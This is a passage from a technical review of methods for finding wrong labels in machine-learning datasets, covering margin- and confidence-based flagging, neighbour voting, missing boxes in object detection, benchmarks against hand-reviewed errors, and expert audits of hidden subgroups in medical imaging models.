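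area under the margin = (1/*T*) × Σ (score of given label − highest other score)

If the mislabelled bird's margins over four passes are −4, −3, −1 and +2, the average is −1.5. An ordinary, correctly labelled dog might have margins of 1, 3, 4 and 6, which average 3.5. By the last pass the model predicts "dog" for both, but their average margins still differ.

A cut-off of zero, though, can wrongly flag many correct labels. In a 100-class dataset with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had a negative average margin. Pleiss and colleagues instead set the cut-off by making some labels wrong on purpose. In a set of 45,000 images with ten classes, they would relabel about 4,100 random images as a made-up eleventh class. The model can learn those labels only by memorising them. Any other image counts as mislabelled if its average margin is below the 99th percentile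 of the relabelled images' margins. A second run relabels a different 4,100 images so that those used in the first run can be checked. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the model has memorised much.

Dataset cartography, from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, records the probability of the given label after each pass and computes two numbers:

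confidence = mean of the probabilities

variability = standard deviation of the probabilities

An item whose label gets probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08 has low confidence and low variability, and such labels are often wrong. An item whose probability moves between 0.2 and 0.8 has high variability. The method assumes that consistently low probabilities come from a wrong label, but they can have other causes. On a dataset where five people had labelled each item, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that low confidence often went with disagreement among those people. A reviewer therefore has to check whether a low-scoring item is mislabelled or ambiguous.

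Li and colleagues developed a label-swap test, based on gradients, for auditors who receive a finished model and have no record of its training. The gradient for an item lists how much each of the model's weights would have to change to make the item's label more probable. The test converts the size of each entry to a share of the total and compares the resulting pattern with the average pattern for each label. It then switches the item to whichever other label has the closest average pattern, recomputes the item's pattern, and flags the item if the new label fits better.

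The pattern survives memorisation because the gradient has the form

gradient = −(1 − *p*) × direction

As the model memorises a label, *p* approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks with the factor 1 − *p*, which is 500 times smaller at *p* = 0.999 than at *p* = 0.5. Dividing by the total removes that factor and leaves the direction, which still reflects that the photograph shows a bird. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the test still flagged 28.9% of the images after 40 passes, and almost all of the flagged labels were wrong. The test took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, compared with about 23 minutes to train the four extra models for confident learning.

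The test mostly missed errors between similar classes, which are the mistakes people are most likely to make. In a 100-class version of the data, it caught 54% of the wrong labels that named an unrelated class, but only 28% of those that named a related one. Li and colleagues therefore treat the share of flagged items as a lower bound on the error rate.

### Disagreement with similar items

Another approach compares an item's label with those of its nearest neighbours in embedding space. If a film is labelled "normal" but seven of its nine nearest neighbours are labelled "collapsed lung", the film is worth rechecking. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) uses this approach because it doesn't require training a model on the suspect labels, which the model could memorise.

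The vote assumes that similar items belong to the same class and that most of their labels are right. Suppose all nine neighbours really show collapsed lungs, and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The majority, five or more labels, will be wrong only 2% of the time. If errors are concentrated in that part of the data and each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong 27% of the time.

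The source of the embeddings also matters. If they come from a model that has memorised the labels, training will have moved each mislabelled item towards the class it was wrongly assigned. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, a vote among ten neighbours flagged 45% of the images after two training passes but only 9% after 40. Embeddings from a model trained on other data avoid this, but they may group films by machine rather than by disease.

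Several recent methods refine the comparison. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, use features from a network's second-to-last layer and the frequency of each label among very similar items to flag labels and suggest replacements. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) adds a second check. It first accepts items whose labels match the majority of their neighbours, then trains a classifier on those items alone and uses it to check the rest. Items that pass are added to the accepted set, and the process repeats. A wrong label accepted early can cause errors in later rounds.

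Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, replace the vote with a statistical test designed for medical images. They simplify the embeddings, fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class, and ask how much better an item fits another class than its own. Imagine an embedding with only one number, in which normal films average 0 and collapsed lungs average 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A film labelled "normal" with a value of 3 lies three standard deviations from its own class and one from the other. The likelihood ratio is

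e<sup>(3² − 1²)/2</sup> = e<sup>4</sup> ≈ 55

in favour of "collapsed lung". The test assumes that each class forms a single cloud. If the normal films fall into two clouds, one for ordinary films and a small one for bedside films, a single distribution will fit the bedside films badly, and the test may flag them when their labels are right.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) found that the best method for detecting wrong labels varied with the kind of error, the number of classes, the model and the length of training, although one method was consistently strong.

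### Missing boxes in object detection

Every item in a classification dataset has a label, so a method can check how probable that label is, but a missing box in an object detection dataset has no label to check. Missing boxes were the most common error in all four of Penquitt and colleagues' datasets when every object was counted. Among larger objects on which annotators largely agreed, badly placed boxes outnumbered missing ones in three of the four datasets.

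Flagging methods run a trained object detector on the image and match its boxes to the annotated ones. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, share 50 units of area and cover 150, which gives 0.33. A predicted box that matches no annotation suggests a missing annotation. If a predicted box overlaps an annotated box of another class, the annotated class may be wrong, and a loose overlap may mean that the annotated box is badly placed.

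Detectors also predict many boxes where there is no object. Penquitt and colleagues found that at most about 2% of all unmatched predictions pointed to real label errors, so the order in which reviewers see them matters a lot. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes three ways to score them. ObjectLab compares predicted and annotated boxes and gives each image a quality score. Loss inspection uses the detector's losses for the class and position of each box. MetaDetect trains another model to estimate the quality of each predicted box.

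In Penquitt and colleagues' test on real errors, a simpler rule, ranking the unmatched boxes by the detector's confidence, beat all three methods on every dataset. The comparison with loss inspection is not quite even, because that method works only with certain detectors and had to use a different one. The other two methods used the same detector as the simple rule.

### Detectors trained on inserted errors

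An auditor who inserts errors into a dataset knows where they are and can train a model to find them. Swayamdipta and colleagues tried this on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank to be filled by one of two nouns. They flipped 1% of the labels, retrained their language model, and fitted a simple classifier to separate flipped from unflipped items by confidence alone. The classifier made no mistakes on a test set built in the same way.

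The classifier flagged only 31 items in the original data. Two of the researchers did a blind check and found that 67% of the flagged items they examined were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. If 13% of all unflagged items had such problems, the classifier would have missed about 5,000 of them. The researchers had flipped labels only on items that were easy for their model, so the classifier probably learned to recognise only the most obvious errors.

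Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, built a more elaborate detector for images whose objects are marked with boxes or outlines. Their program alters each object's annotation with a set probability, such as 20%. It deletes the annotation, changes its class, or adds an annotation for an invented object elsewhere in the image. A network then learns to mark the altered places. It receives the photograph, the altered annotations, another model's predictions and, for most datasets, a map of where the annotations and predictions differ. Leaving out the photograph improved the results slightly, which suggests that the network mainly learns which differences between annotations and predictions indicate label errors.

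The method assumes that real errors resemble the inserted ones. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the detector found 96% of the inserted errors and 70% of the known real ones. Its precision fell from 40% to 7%, mostly because there were only 459 known real errors to find, compared with 3,106 inserted ones, while both tests produced about 4,500 false alarms. The researchers describe their list of real errors as incomplete. The inserted errors also differ from real ones because the program picks a wrong class at random. It may turn a car into a traffic light, whereas an annotator is more likely to confuse a car with a van.

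### Errors that the model has learned

All these methods look for a conflict between a label and the rest of the data. If an error is systematic enough, there is no conflict. In a version of the earlier hospital example, all 100 bedside films among the 1,000 show collapsed lungs but are labelled "normal". A model trained on three-quarters of the data, including about 75 of the bedside films, predicts "normal" with a probability of perhaps 0.95 for the other 25.

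Every signal then indicates that the labels are correct. The loss is only 0.05. The margin is positive from early in training, because no similar film is labelled differently. The nearest neighbours are other bedside films with the same wrong label. Confident learning counts the films as confidently normal and, if the other labels are right, estimates an error rate of about 0% when the true rate is 10%. Holding out part of the data does not help, since the part used for training contains the same mistake.

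Something like this seems to have happened with KITTI, the street-scene dataset whose annotators left many small objects without a box. Two recent detectors trained on its annotations scored 75 and 79 out of 100 against the original boxes but only 27 against Penquitt and colleagues' fuller set. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, scored 29 against the original boxes and 39 against the fuller set. The detectors trained on KITTI had apparently learned to skip what the annotators skipped, so they would be poor tools for finding its missing boxes.

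Automatic flagging can miss errors even when they affect only part of a group. Pleiss and colleagues describe a dataset in which 40% of the birds are labelled "dog" and the rest are labelled correctly. For every bird, the model learns to predict "bird" with a probability of about 0.6 and "dog" with about 0.4, so the right and wrong labels have similar margins. The images deliberately mislabelled with an invented eleventh class get a probability of only about 1/11 for their label. The mislabelled birds score much better than these images and escape the cut-off.

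Confident learning should cope better with this case, because its threshold for "bird" also drops to about 0.6, and many of the birds labelled "dog" still reach it. But it can still perform poorly. When Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in a 100-class dataset to a related class, confident learning ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one only 69% of the time.

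If most of a group's labels are wrong, automated methods can flag the correct ones as errors. A model trained on ChestX-ray14's "emphysema" films would probably associate the label with air under the skin, which most of them show, and flag the few that show the lung disease. Oakden-Rayner's hand review caught the confusion because it did not depend on a model trained on the same labels.

### Rare items with correct labels

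A correct label on an unusual item also breaks the patterns in the data. Suppose three of the 80 photographs labelled "dog" show hairless dogs, and the dataset also has a few dozen photographs of hairless cats. The model that predicts the label for one of the hairless dogs has trained on at most two others. It may well give "cat" a probability of 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so confident learning counts the photograph as a cat mislabelled "dog".

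A vote among neighbours does no better. Two of the nine nearest photographs are hairless dogs and seven are hairless cats, so the vote goes to "cat". A photograph needs five neighbours with its own label to win, and a dog in a group of five has at most four. If all the other photographs nearby are cats, hairless dogs in a group of five or fewer will always lose the vote, even if every label in the dataset is correct.

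George and colleagues explain why the data alone cannot always show whether an unusual label is wrong. An exception is probably an error if it lies in a region of the data with many items, nearly all of which share another label. In a region with only a few items and mixed labels, the odd one out may be a mistake, a rare but valid case, or a sign that the region lies on the border between two classes. As a working definition, they count a label as wrong if its true probability, given the item, falls below a chosen threshold. They acknowledge that this definition may not suit work on under-represented groups, where the improbable cases are the ones that matter.

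An item can also look unusual only to the model. Northcutt and colleagues ran confident learning on Amazon reviews with a simple model that averages the meanings of words and short phrases. It handled most reviews sensibly but flagged sarcastic ones, such as a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The method suggested five stars. The customer clearly meant the one star, but the words taken separately sound like praise. A model that could detect sarcasm would probably not have flagged the review, so a better model can remove some of these false alarms.

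Some methods flag far more correctly labelled items than others. On CIFAR-100, whose labels are mostly right, an older method based on repeated cross-validation flagged 27% of the images, while Pleiss and colleagues' method flagged 13%. Removing the 27% made the trained model worse, and removing the 13% made it slightly better. The older method probably flagged many images that were difficult but correctly labelled.

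Reviewers should therefore record which flagged labels turn out to be right and why those items looked odd. If several of these items resemble one another, as the hairless dogs do, they may belong to a hidden subgroup that the model has not learned to handle.

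## How many wrong labels each method finds

To measure how many wrong labels a method finds, researchers need a list of errors that does not come from that method. Such lists used to be rare, so in most tests researchers either inserted errors into a dataset or asked people to check only the flagged items. In 2025 and 2026, several teams reviewed whole datasets by hand and compared the errors they found with the methods' output. The methods often found half or fewer of the real errors.

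### Ten test sets in 2021

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Crowd workers then checked every flagged item in eight datasets and a random sample of flagged items in the two largest, with five workers judging each item. For most datasets, they saw the given label and the model's preferred label in random order and could choose either, both or neither. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items they checked as errors, and the estimated error rate of the test sets was 3.3%. Both figures varied widely between datasets.

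| Dataset | Flagged items checked | Confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

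These checks measure precision but not recall, because nobody has looked at the unflagged items. In the hospital example, the software found 24 of 30 wrong labels, a recall of 80%. If the dataset had 100 wrong labels, recall would be 24%, but the flagged films would look the same. The 3.3% average is therefore a minimum.

For ImageNet, the researchers also checked unflagged images. Experts reviewed one random flagged image and one random unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes, except that 66 classes had no flagged image. At least two experts judged each image, and they settled disagreements together. They spent 67 seconds per image on average, compared with the crowd workers' 5 seconds. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. ImageNet has about eight times as many unflagged images as flagged ones, so most of the errors were among the unflagged:

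flagged: 5,440 × 0.414 ≈ 2,250 errors

unflagged: 44,560 × 0.160 ≈ 7,130 errors

That makes about 9,400 errors, or 19% of the images, and confident learning found only 24% of those errors. The estimate is rough because the sample gives a class with one flagged image as much weight as a class with 40. Using the 2,916 errors that crowd workers confirmed instead of the 2,250 raises recall to 29%.

The results also depend on the definition of an error. More than half of the errors in unflagged images were in images that showed both the given class and another one. If only images that did not show the given class count as errors, about 4,600 remain, or 9% of the images, and recall rises to a third. Volkov and colleagues later relabelled all 50,000 images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images showed more than one class.

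### Documents, skin photographs and text

Confident learning did about as poorly on scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares it with a review of 40,000 test pages from a collection of documents sorted by type. The review found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages. Confident learning, run with eleven models, estimated error rates of only 2.0% to 6.0%, and at its default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Some of the doubtful pages may be ambiguous rather than mislabeled, but an auditor who relied on the automatic estimate would probably still have thought the dataset much cleaner than it was.

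Confident learning did no better than chance at finding wrong labels in *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), a study of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases covering 114 diagnoses. The dataset's makers had taken the diagnoses from captions in online atlases. Crowd workers with medical knowledge judged whether each label was clearly wrong. The team combined their answers, weighted by each worker's estimated skill, and had experts check a sample. By this standard, 32% of the labels were wrong.

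The team measured how often each method ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would score 50%. Confident learning scored 48%, and SelfClean, which uses embeddings learned without labels, scored 58%. Some of the same researchers developed SelfClean. A model trained on the labels probably had little reliable pattern to learn, because a third of the labels were wrong and many diagnoses look alike. The reference labels may also partly explain the low scores, because the workers agreed less about wrong labels than about duplicates or off-topic pictures.

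In text datasets, annotators can also leave labels out. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked lines of text in several languages with attributes of the speaker, such as "male" or "vegetarian". An expert then reviewed lines where a language model disagreed with the annotators. The annotators' labels were mostly right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but they often left out about half of the labels that applied (recall of about 0.5). For example, the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was missing the "vegetarian" label.

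Recall on the full dataset was probably higher than 0.5, because the review left out the easy lines on which the model and the annotators agreed. The review also could not find labels that both had missed.

### Missing pedestrians in KITTI

In object detection, a reviewer has to search the whole image for missing labels. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* measured how much work this search takes and how much of it software could replace. Crowd workers re-annotated the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI street scenes. Some drew boxes around every person they could find, and others then judged whether each box held a pedestrian, which in KITTI means someone standing or walking.

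| Task | Strategy | Seconds per box |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Draw the box directly | 44 |
| Drawing | Mark each person with a point, then draw the box | 93 |
| Drawing | Combine both (used for the reference) | 104 |
| Judging | One question, 11 answers | 38 |
| Judging | Two questions, 22 answers | 57 |
| Judging | Two questions, with extra answers for disputed boxes | 78 |
| Judging | About 48 answers per box (used for the reference) | 125 |

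The fastest combination takes 82 seconds per box, while the reference took 229 seconds, not counting the manual removal of duplicate boxes. The reference's 3,078 boxes therefore took about 195 hours, or roughly €880 at the workers' wage of €4.50 an hour. Software that proposes boxes saves the drawing time, but people still have to judge each proposal.

Among pedestrians at least 25 pixels high on whom the workers largely agreed, the reference contained 330 whom the original annotators had missed or boxed badly. The object detectors YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN had predicted boxes for 186 and 260 of them, respectively. Flagging methods only rank the boxes that a detector predicts, so they could have found at most 56% of the errors with YOLOX and 79% with Cascade R-CNN. When the researchers also counted smaller and less certain figures, up to 66% of the errors were impossible to find this way. Most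 of the automated approaches could still find 150 to 200 errors at no more than the cost of the cheapest manual strategy.

The cheap relabelling strategies, which asked only "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred errors, more than they removed. Chance explains part of this. Suppose 70% of all workers would call a distant figure a pedestrian, and the rule accepts a box only if more than 80% of the answers are "yes". A panel of 11 needs at least nine "yes" answers and would accept the box 31% of the time, while a panel of 48 needs at least 39 and would accept it only about 6% of the time. A small panel will therefore often put borderline items on the wrong side of the threshold, even if every worker answers carefully.

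### Four re-annotated datasets

Penquitt and colleagues extended this kind of test to all object classes in KITTI, Cityscapes and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. For most images, three annotators in turn searched for one class at a time and marked every possible object with a point. Two more drew or corrected a box around each object, and at least 11 then chose its class, with extra answers for disputed cases. Experts removed duplicates. The project paid for 5,000 hours of annotation.

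The team then compared the new boxes with the original ones and tested how well automated methods found the differences. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Cityscapes | KITTI | COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by detector confidence | 34.2 | 59.3 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| ObjectLab | 29.7 | 36.9 | 30.8 | 25.7 |
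| MetaDetect | 28.1 | 24.3 | 31.1 | 36.1 |
| Loss inspection | 26.0 | 22.9 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| Checking every unmatched box | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

The confidence ranking beat the specialised methods on every dataset, with precision between 28% and 57% and recall between 44% and 62%. The figures for all four ranking methods are somewhat optimistic because the team used the cut-off that gave each method its best F1 score, which an auditor without the reference annotations could not know.

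Which method leads also depends on which errors are counted. When the team counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed, MetaDetect came first on three of the four datasets. It led by a wide margin on KITTI (40.7 to 28.8) but by less than one point on COCO and Pascal VOC. The evidence supports starting with the simple ranking, since it needs no extra model, but does not show that it is always best.

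The detector mattered more than the method. Replacing Grounding DINO, the detector used for most of the table, with Cascade R-CNN lowered the confidence ranking's score from 43.5 to 24.8 on COCO and from 44.1 to 9.7 on Pascal VOC. The drop is unsurprising because Cascade R-CNN was the weaker detector on both datasets.

On KITTI, Cascade R-CNN matched the original boxes much better than Grounding DINO, with an average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors) of 54 compared with 25. But its confidence ranking found label errors with an F1 of only 29.3, about half of Grounding DINO's 59.3. Like the other detectors trained on KITTI, it had probably learned to skip objects that the annotators skipped. A detector's score on the original labels is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will find errors in them.

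### The cost of a longer search on COCO

In the 5,000 COCO images, the comparison found 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 badly placed ones and 254 wrong classes, for a total of 24,209 errors. The confidence ranking had a recall of 51.1% and a precision of 37.9%. The number of reviews this takes is the number of errors found divided by the precision:

24,209 × 0.511 / 0.379 ≈ 33,000 reviews

Checking every unmatched box finds 98.3% of the errors, but only 2.1% of the boxes point to one:

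24,209 × 0.983 / 0.021 ≈ 1.1 million reviews

The first 12,400 errors take 2.6 reviews each, and the next 11,400 take nearly 100 each.

According to the recorded annotation times, collecting 11 answers about one COCO object took 21 seconds in total. At that rate, a rough estimate is 190 hours for the 33,000 reviews and 6,600 hours for the 1.1 million. By the same recorded times, re-annotating all 5,000 images from scratch would take roughly 1,700 hours, about half of it spent searching for objects. The confidence ranking therefore takes much less time than re-annotating if finding half of the errors is enough. If nearly all of them must be found, re-annotating the images takes less time than checking every unmatched box.

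Collecting only one answer per box would cut the 6,600 hours to about 700, but it would let in more mistakes. Nearly all of the 1.1 million boxes are false alarms, so a reviewer who wrongly accepted 2% of the false alarms would add about 22,000 false objects to the dataset, almost as many as the real errors.

### Why artificial errors are easier to find

Earlier tests of ObjectLab and loss inspection relied mainly on inserted errors and gave better results than Penquitt and colleagues found on real ones. One likely reason is that many boxes deleted at random belong to large, obvious objects, which a detector can easily find, while real annotators mostly miss small or partly hidden objects. Four-fifths of COCO's missing boxes were for objects less than 40 pixels high, and the detectors tended to miss small objects too.

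Inserted errors also tend to be random, while real ones are often systematic. If annotators leave out every distant car, a detector trained on their boxes learns to ignore distant cars.

Precision also drops when real errors are rarer than the inserted ones. This happened on Cityscapes with the detector that Penquitt and colleagues trained on inserted errors. Gröger and colleagues add that each study inserts errors differently, which makes results hard to compare and may favour the researchers' own method.

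Artificial errors are still useful for checking that a method works at all, because one that cannot find randomly deleted boxes is unlikely to find those that annotators missed.

### Errors in the reference annotations

The reference annotations for the four detection datasets were also made by people and are also incomplete. Experts looked for objects without a bounding box in 600 random images from each of three datasets and in all 500 Cityscapes validation images.

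| Dataset | Missing from the original annotations | Missing from the new annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |

The new annotators missed some objects that the original annotators had found. In COCO, 3,057 original boxes had no counterpart in the new annotations, and a manual review accepted two-thirds of them as real objects. If a method flags an object that both groups missed, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm, so true precision is probably somewhat higher than reported. True recall may be lower, because objects that both groups missed are likely to be hard for a detector to find too.

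The datasets' own labeling rules allow many of the counted errors. COCO's annotators could draw one box around a dense group, whereas Penquitt and colleagues wanted a box for every object. This helps explain why the number of carrots rose from 371 to 2,039. In KITTI, more than half of the 30,903 counted errors lie in the "don't care" regions. The confidence ranking scores high there partly because it finds objects that the dataset's makers chose not to label.

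The benchmark also provides little evidence about wrong classes, which make up only 1% of the COCO errors. It probably undercounts them. An expert who checked 200 original COCO labels found six that were certainly wrong, which suggests between 500 and 2,400 wrong classes in the whole set (95% Wilson interval). The benchmark counted 254, perhaps partly because it counts a wrong class only if the old and new boxes overlap closely. The results on ImageNet, scanned documents and skin photographs are better evidence about wrong classes.

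Another weakness is that annotators saw a proposed class before choosing an object's class, and they tend to accept a suggested answer. To measure the effect, the team had 11 annotators classify 1,000 objects from each dataset, and from each of COCO's broad categories, without a proposal. For COCO's kitchen objects, the average share of votes for the proposed class was 90% with the proposal shown and 73% without it. The difference was 7 points for Pascal VOC and 6 for Cityscapes. KITTI showed no such bias.

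Crowd workers seem to have made the same kind of mistake in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. One ImageNet photograph labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a true scorpion. The workers accepted the model's label, "scorpion". On the flagged images that both crowd workers and experts reviewed, the workers chose the model's label for 25% and the experts for 18%. The experts more often said that neither label fitted.

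An auditor who shows reviewers the software's guess may therefore overestimate the software's precision and replace one wrong label with another. Hiding the guess slows the review, and annotators in the object detection study took about twice as long without one. Penquitt and colleagues instead used the 1,000-object samples to estimate the bias and adjust the remaining answers, which cut the excess for kitchen objects from 17 points to 7.

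## Finding hidden subgroups by expert review

The hospital can discover that its classifier fails on bedside films only if someone thinks to group the films by the machine that took them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two ways for experts to find subgroups like this. In schema completion, experts list the subgroups that might matter before they see the model's results, and then label them. In error auditing, an expert reviews the model's mistakes and looks for what they have in common. Both can be done on the test data alone, so nobody has to relabel a large training set.

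### Listing the subgroups in advance

In schema completion, an expert first writes a fuller list of labels, which might divide "collapsed lung" by the size of the collapse, whether the patient has a chest drain and the type of X-ray machine. Reviewers label every test film for each property, and the auditor then calculates the model's accuracy within each group. Because the list is written before the review, a professional body could agree on it and ask every developer to report results for the same groups.

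Review time grows with the number of properties to be labelled. The radiologists who checked 1,344 chest films for a single yes-or-no label took about six seconds per film. At that pace, labelling ten properties on 1,000 films would take about 17 hours, and many properties take longer to judge. Combinations of properties are harder still, because a group such as "small collapses on bedside films of patients over 80" may contain only two or three films.

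Expert review misses any subgroup that the experts did not think to list. If nobody lists patients imaged with the bedside machine, the classifier can pass every test and still fail on them. Lists also go out of date when a new treatment changes how images look or a new disease appears.

### Reading the model's mistakes

In an error audit, an expert reviews the model's false positives and false negatives, preferably alongside some cases the model got right. If a feature seems more common among the mistakes, reviewers label it across the whole test set and compare the model's performance on cases with and without it.

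In the hospital example, the classifier misclassifies 95 of the 1,000 films, and 50 of those come from the bedside machine. Bedside films make up 53% of the mistakes but only 5.5% of the correct answers (50 of 905). A radiologist who can recognise a bedside film would probably notice the pattern quickly. Reading the 95 misclassified films at a minute each takes about an hour and a half, and only one new property then needs labelling.

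Rare subgroups are much harder to spot this way. If only five of the films came from the bedside machine and the classifier got half of them wrong, the expert would have to notice those two or three errors among about 50 others. The expert also has to see what the films share, and some differences between patients don't show up in an image.

Like automatic flagging, an error audit misses wrong labels that the model has learned. It also misses films that the model gets right for a bad reason. Liu and colleagues recommend counting a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it for a bad reason, but an auditor who reviews only wrong answers will not see these cases.

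### An experiment with known subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first measured how much accuracy can differ between subgroups on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 60,000 small photographs. The images fall into 20 broad classes, each made up of five equally large narrow ones. They trained a classifier on the broad labels only, then used the narrow labels to measure its accuracy on each subgroup. In some broad classes, accuracy on the worst subgroup was more than 30 points lower than on the class as a whole.

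Any groups of images would show some variation between them. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class and repeated the measurement. The variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so most of the original variation came from real differences between the subgroups. About a third of the variance remained between the shuffled groups, so a modest gap found in an audit may not reflect a real difference.

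The researchers then damaged the training data for one subgroup at a time, by either removing 75% of its images or giving 25% of them a wrong broad label. The table shows the share of images that the classifier assigned to the right broad class.

| Images tested | Original training data | 75% of subgroup removed | 25% of subgroup mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| All marine mammals | 69% | 65% | 67% |
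| Mountains | 90% | 71% | 73% |
| All outdoor scenes | 87% | 82% | 82% |

Removing mountains from the training data lowered performance by 19 points on mountains but only 5 on outdoor scenes as a whole. Mountains are a fifth of that class, so their decline accounts for 19/5 = 3.8 of the 5 points, and performance on the other scenes must have fallen slightly too. Dolphins and mountains were each easier than average for their class at first, so a fault in the training data can take a subgroup from better than average to worse while barely changing the class average.

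### Hip fractures and worn joints

The researchers applied schema completion to a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model's AUC was 0.994. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A radiologist labelled the 643 fractures by location and by how far the bone had moved.

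The model's sensitivity was 0.981 overall, 0.911 for cervical fractures (through the neck of the thigh bone) and 0.900 for subtle fractures (where the broken ends have hardly shifted). It missed about 12 of 643 fractures. About seven of those were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. There were only 38 subtle fractures, and the Wilson interval for their sensitivity runs from about 77% to 96%, so the size of the gap between their sensitivity and the overall figure is uncertain. The subgroups' AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall AUC.

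The gap was larger in MURA, a set of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays. The researchers trained a model on the original "normal" and "abnormal" labels and tested it on the 714 studies that Oakden-Rayner had relabelled by type of abnormality. AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for implanted metal and 0.76 for degenerative disease (worn joints).

Worn joints were the most common of these abnormalities and metal was the rarest, yet the model did better on metal, so the size of a subgroup does not determine how well a model handles it. Metal is bright and sharply outlined on an X-ray, whereas worn joints can be faint, and the original radiologists had often not marked them as abnormal. The researchers did not think the failure on worn joints would matter much to patients, because worn joints are rarely an unexpected or urgent finding. Auditors therefore have to consider the consequences of a failure as well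 as its size.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A radiologist found the most serious failure by auditing the errors of a model trained on ChestX-ray14. Many of the patients whose collapsed lung it missed had no chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest. The radiologist then labelled which test films showed a drain. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a threshold where the model wrongly flagged half of the negative films, it still missed 15% of the cases without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one.

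An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a patient with a drain is already being treated and is in much less danger. A hospital would want the model mainly to find untreated patients, but it did worst on them. Neither the 0.87 average nor a breakdown by age or sex would have revealed this. The gap between treated and untreated patients suggests that the model relied partly on seeing the drain.

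The study gives the share of collapsed lungs with a drain as 80%, but its other figures suggest a lower share in the test. Overall sensitivity is an average of the two groups' sensitivities, weighted by size, and the reported values fit if about 64% of the cases had a drain:

0.64 × 0.99 + 0.36 × 0.85 = 0.94

A later count in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) agrees, with drains in 1,692 (63%) of the test set's 2,665 films labelled as collapsed lungs. The 80% probably describes only the correctly labelled films. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports even lower shares elsewhere in the dataset, with drains in 43% of women's films and 50% of men's among 3,543 other films labelled as collapsed lungs.

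Wrong labels may explain much of the gap in AUC. In Oakden-Rayner's earlier hand review, only about 60% of the "collapsed lung" labels on films without a drain were right. Suppose a perfect model is scored against such labels. It ranks the real collapses above every normal film, but the 40% that are really normal land above or below other normal films at random. Its AUC is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

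which is close to the 0.77 that the study found. The overall AUC matched a published result for the dataset, so the study probably did score the model against the dataset's own labels. The 60% is only a rough figure, but the researchers themselves name better labels as one reason to expect a higher score on films with drains. A test on films whose diagnosis radiologists had confirmed would show how much of the gap comes from the model.

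### Later tests of the drain effect

Other teams have mostly found the same pattern. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) repeated the comparison on ChestX-ray14, using the original radiologist's drain labels, and on CheXpert, a second large collection. Pedersen and colleagues report that models did worse on films without drains in both collections. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues tested six newer models that learn from images and written reports together. Five did better on films with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score based on precision and recall. The sixth did no better than guessing at detecting collapsed lungs in another dataset. All these tests used diagnoses that software had extracted from reports, so they share the original study's weakness.

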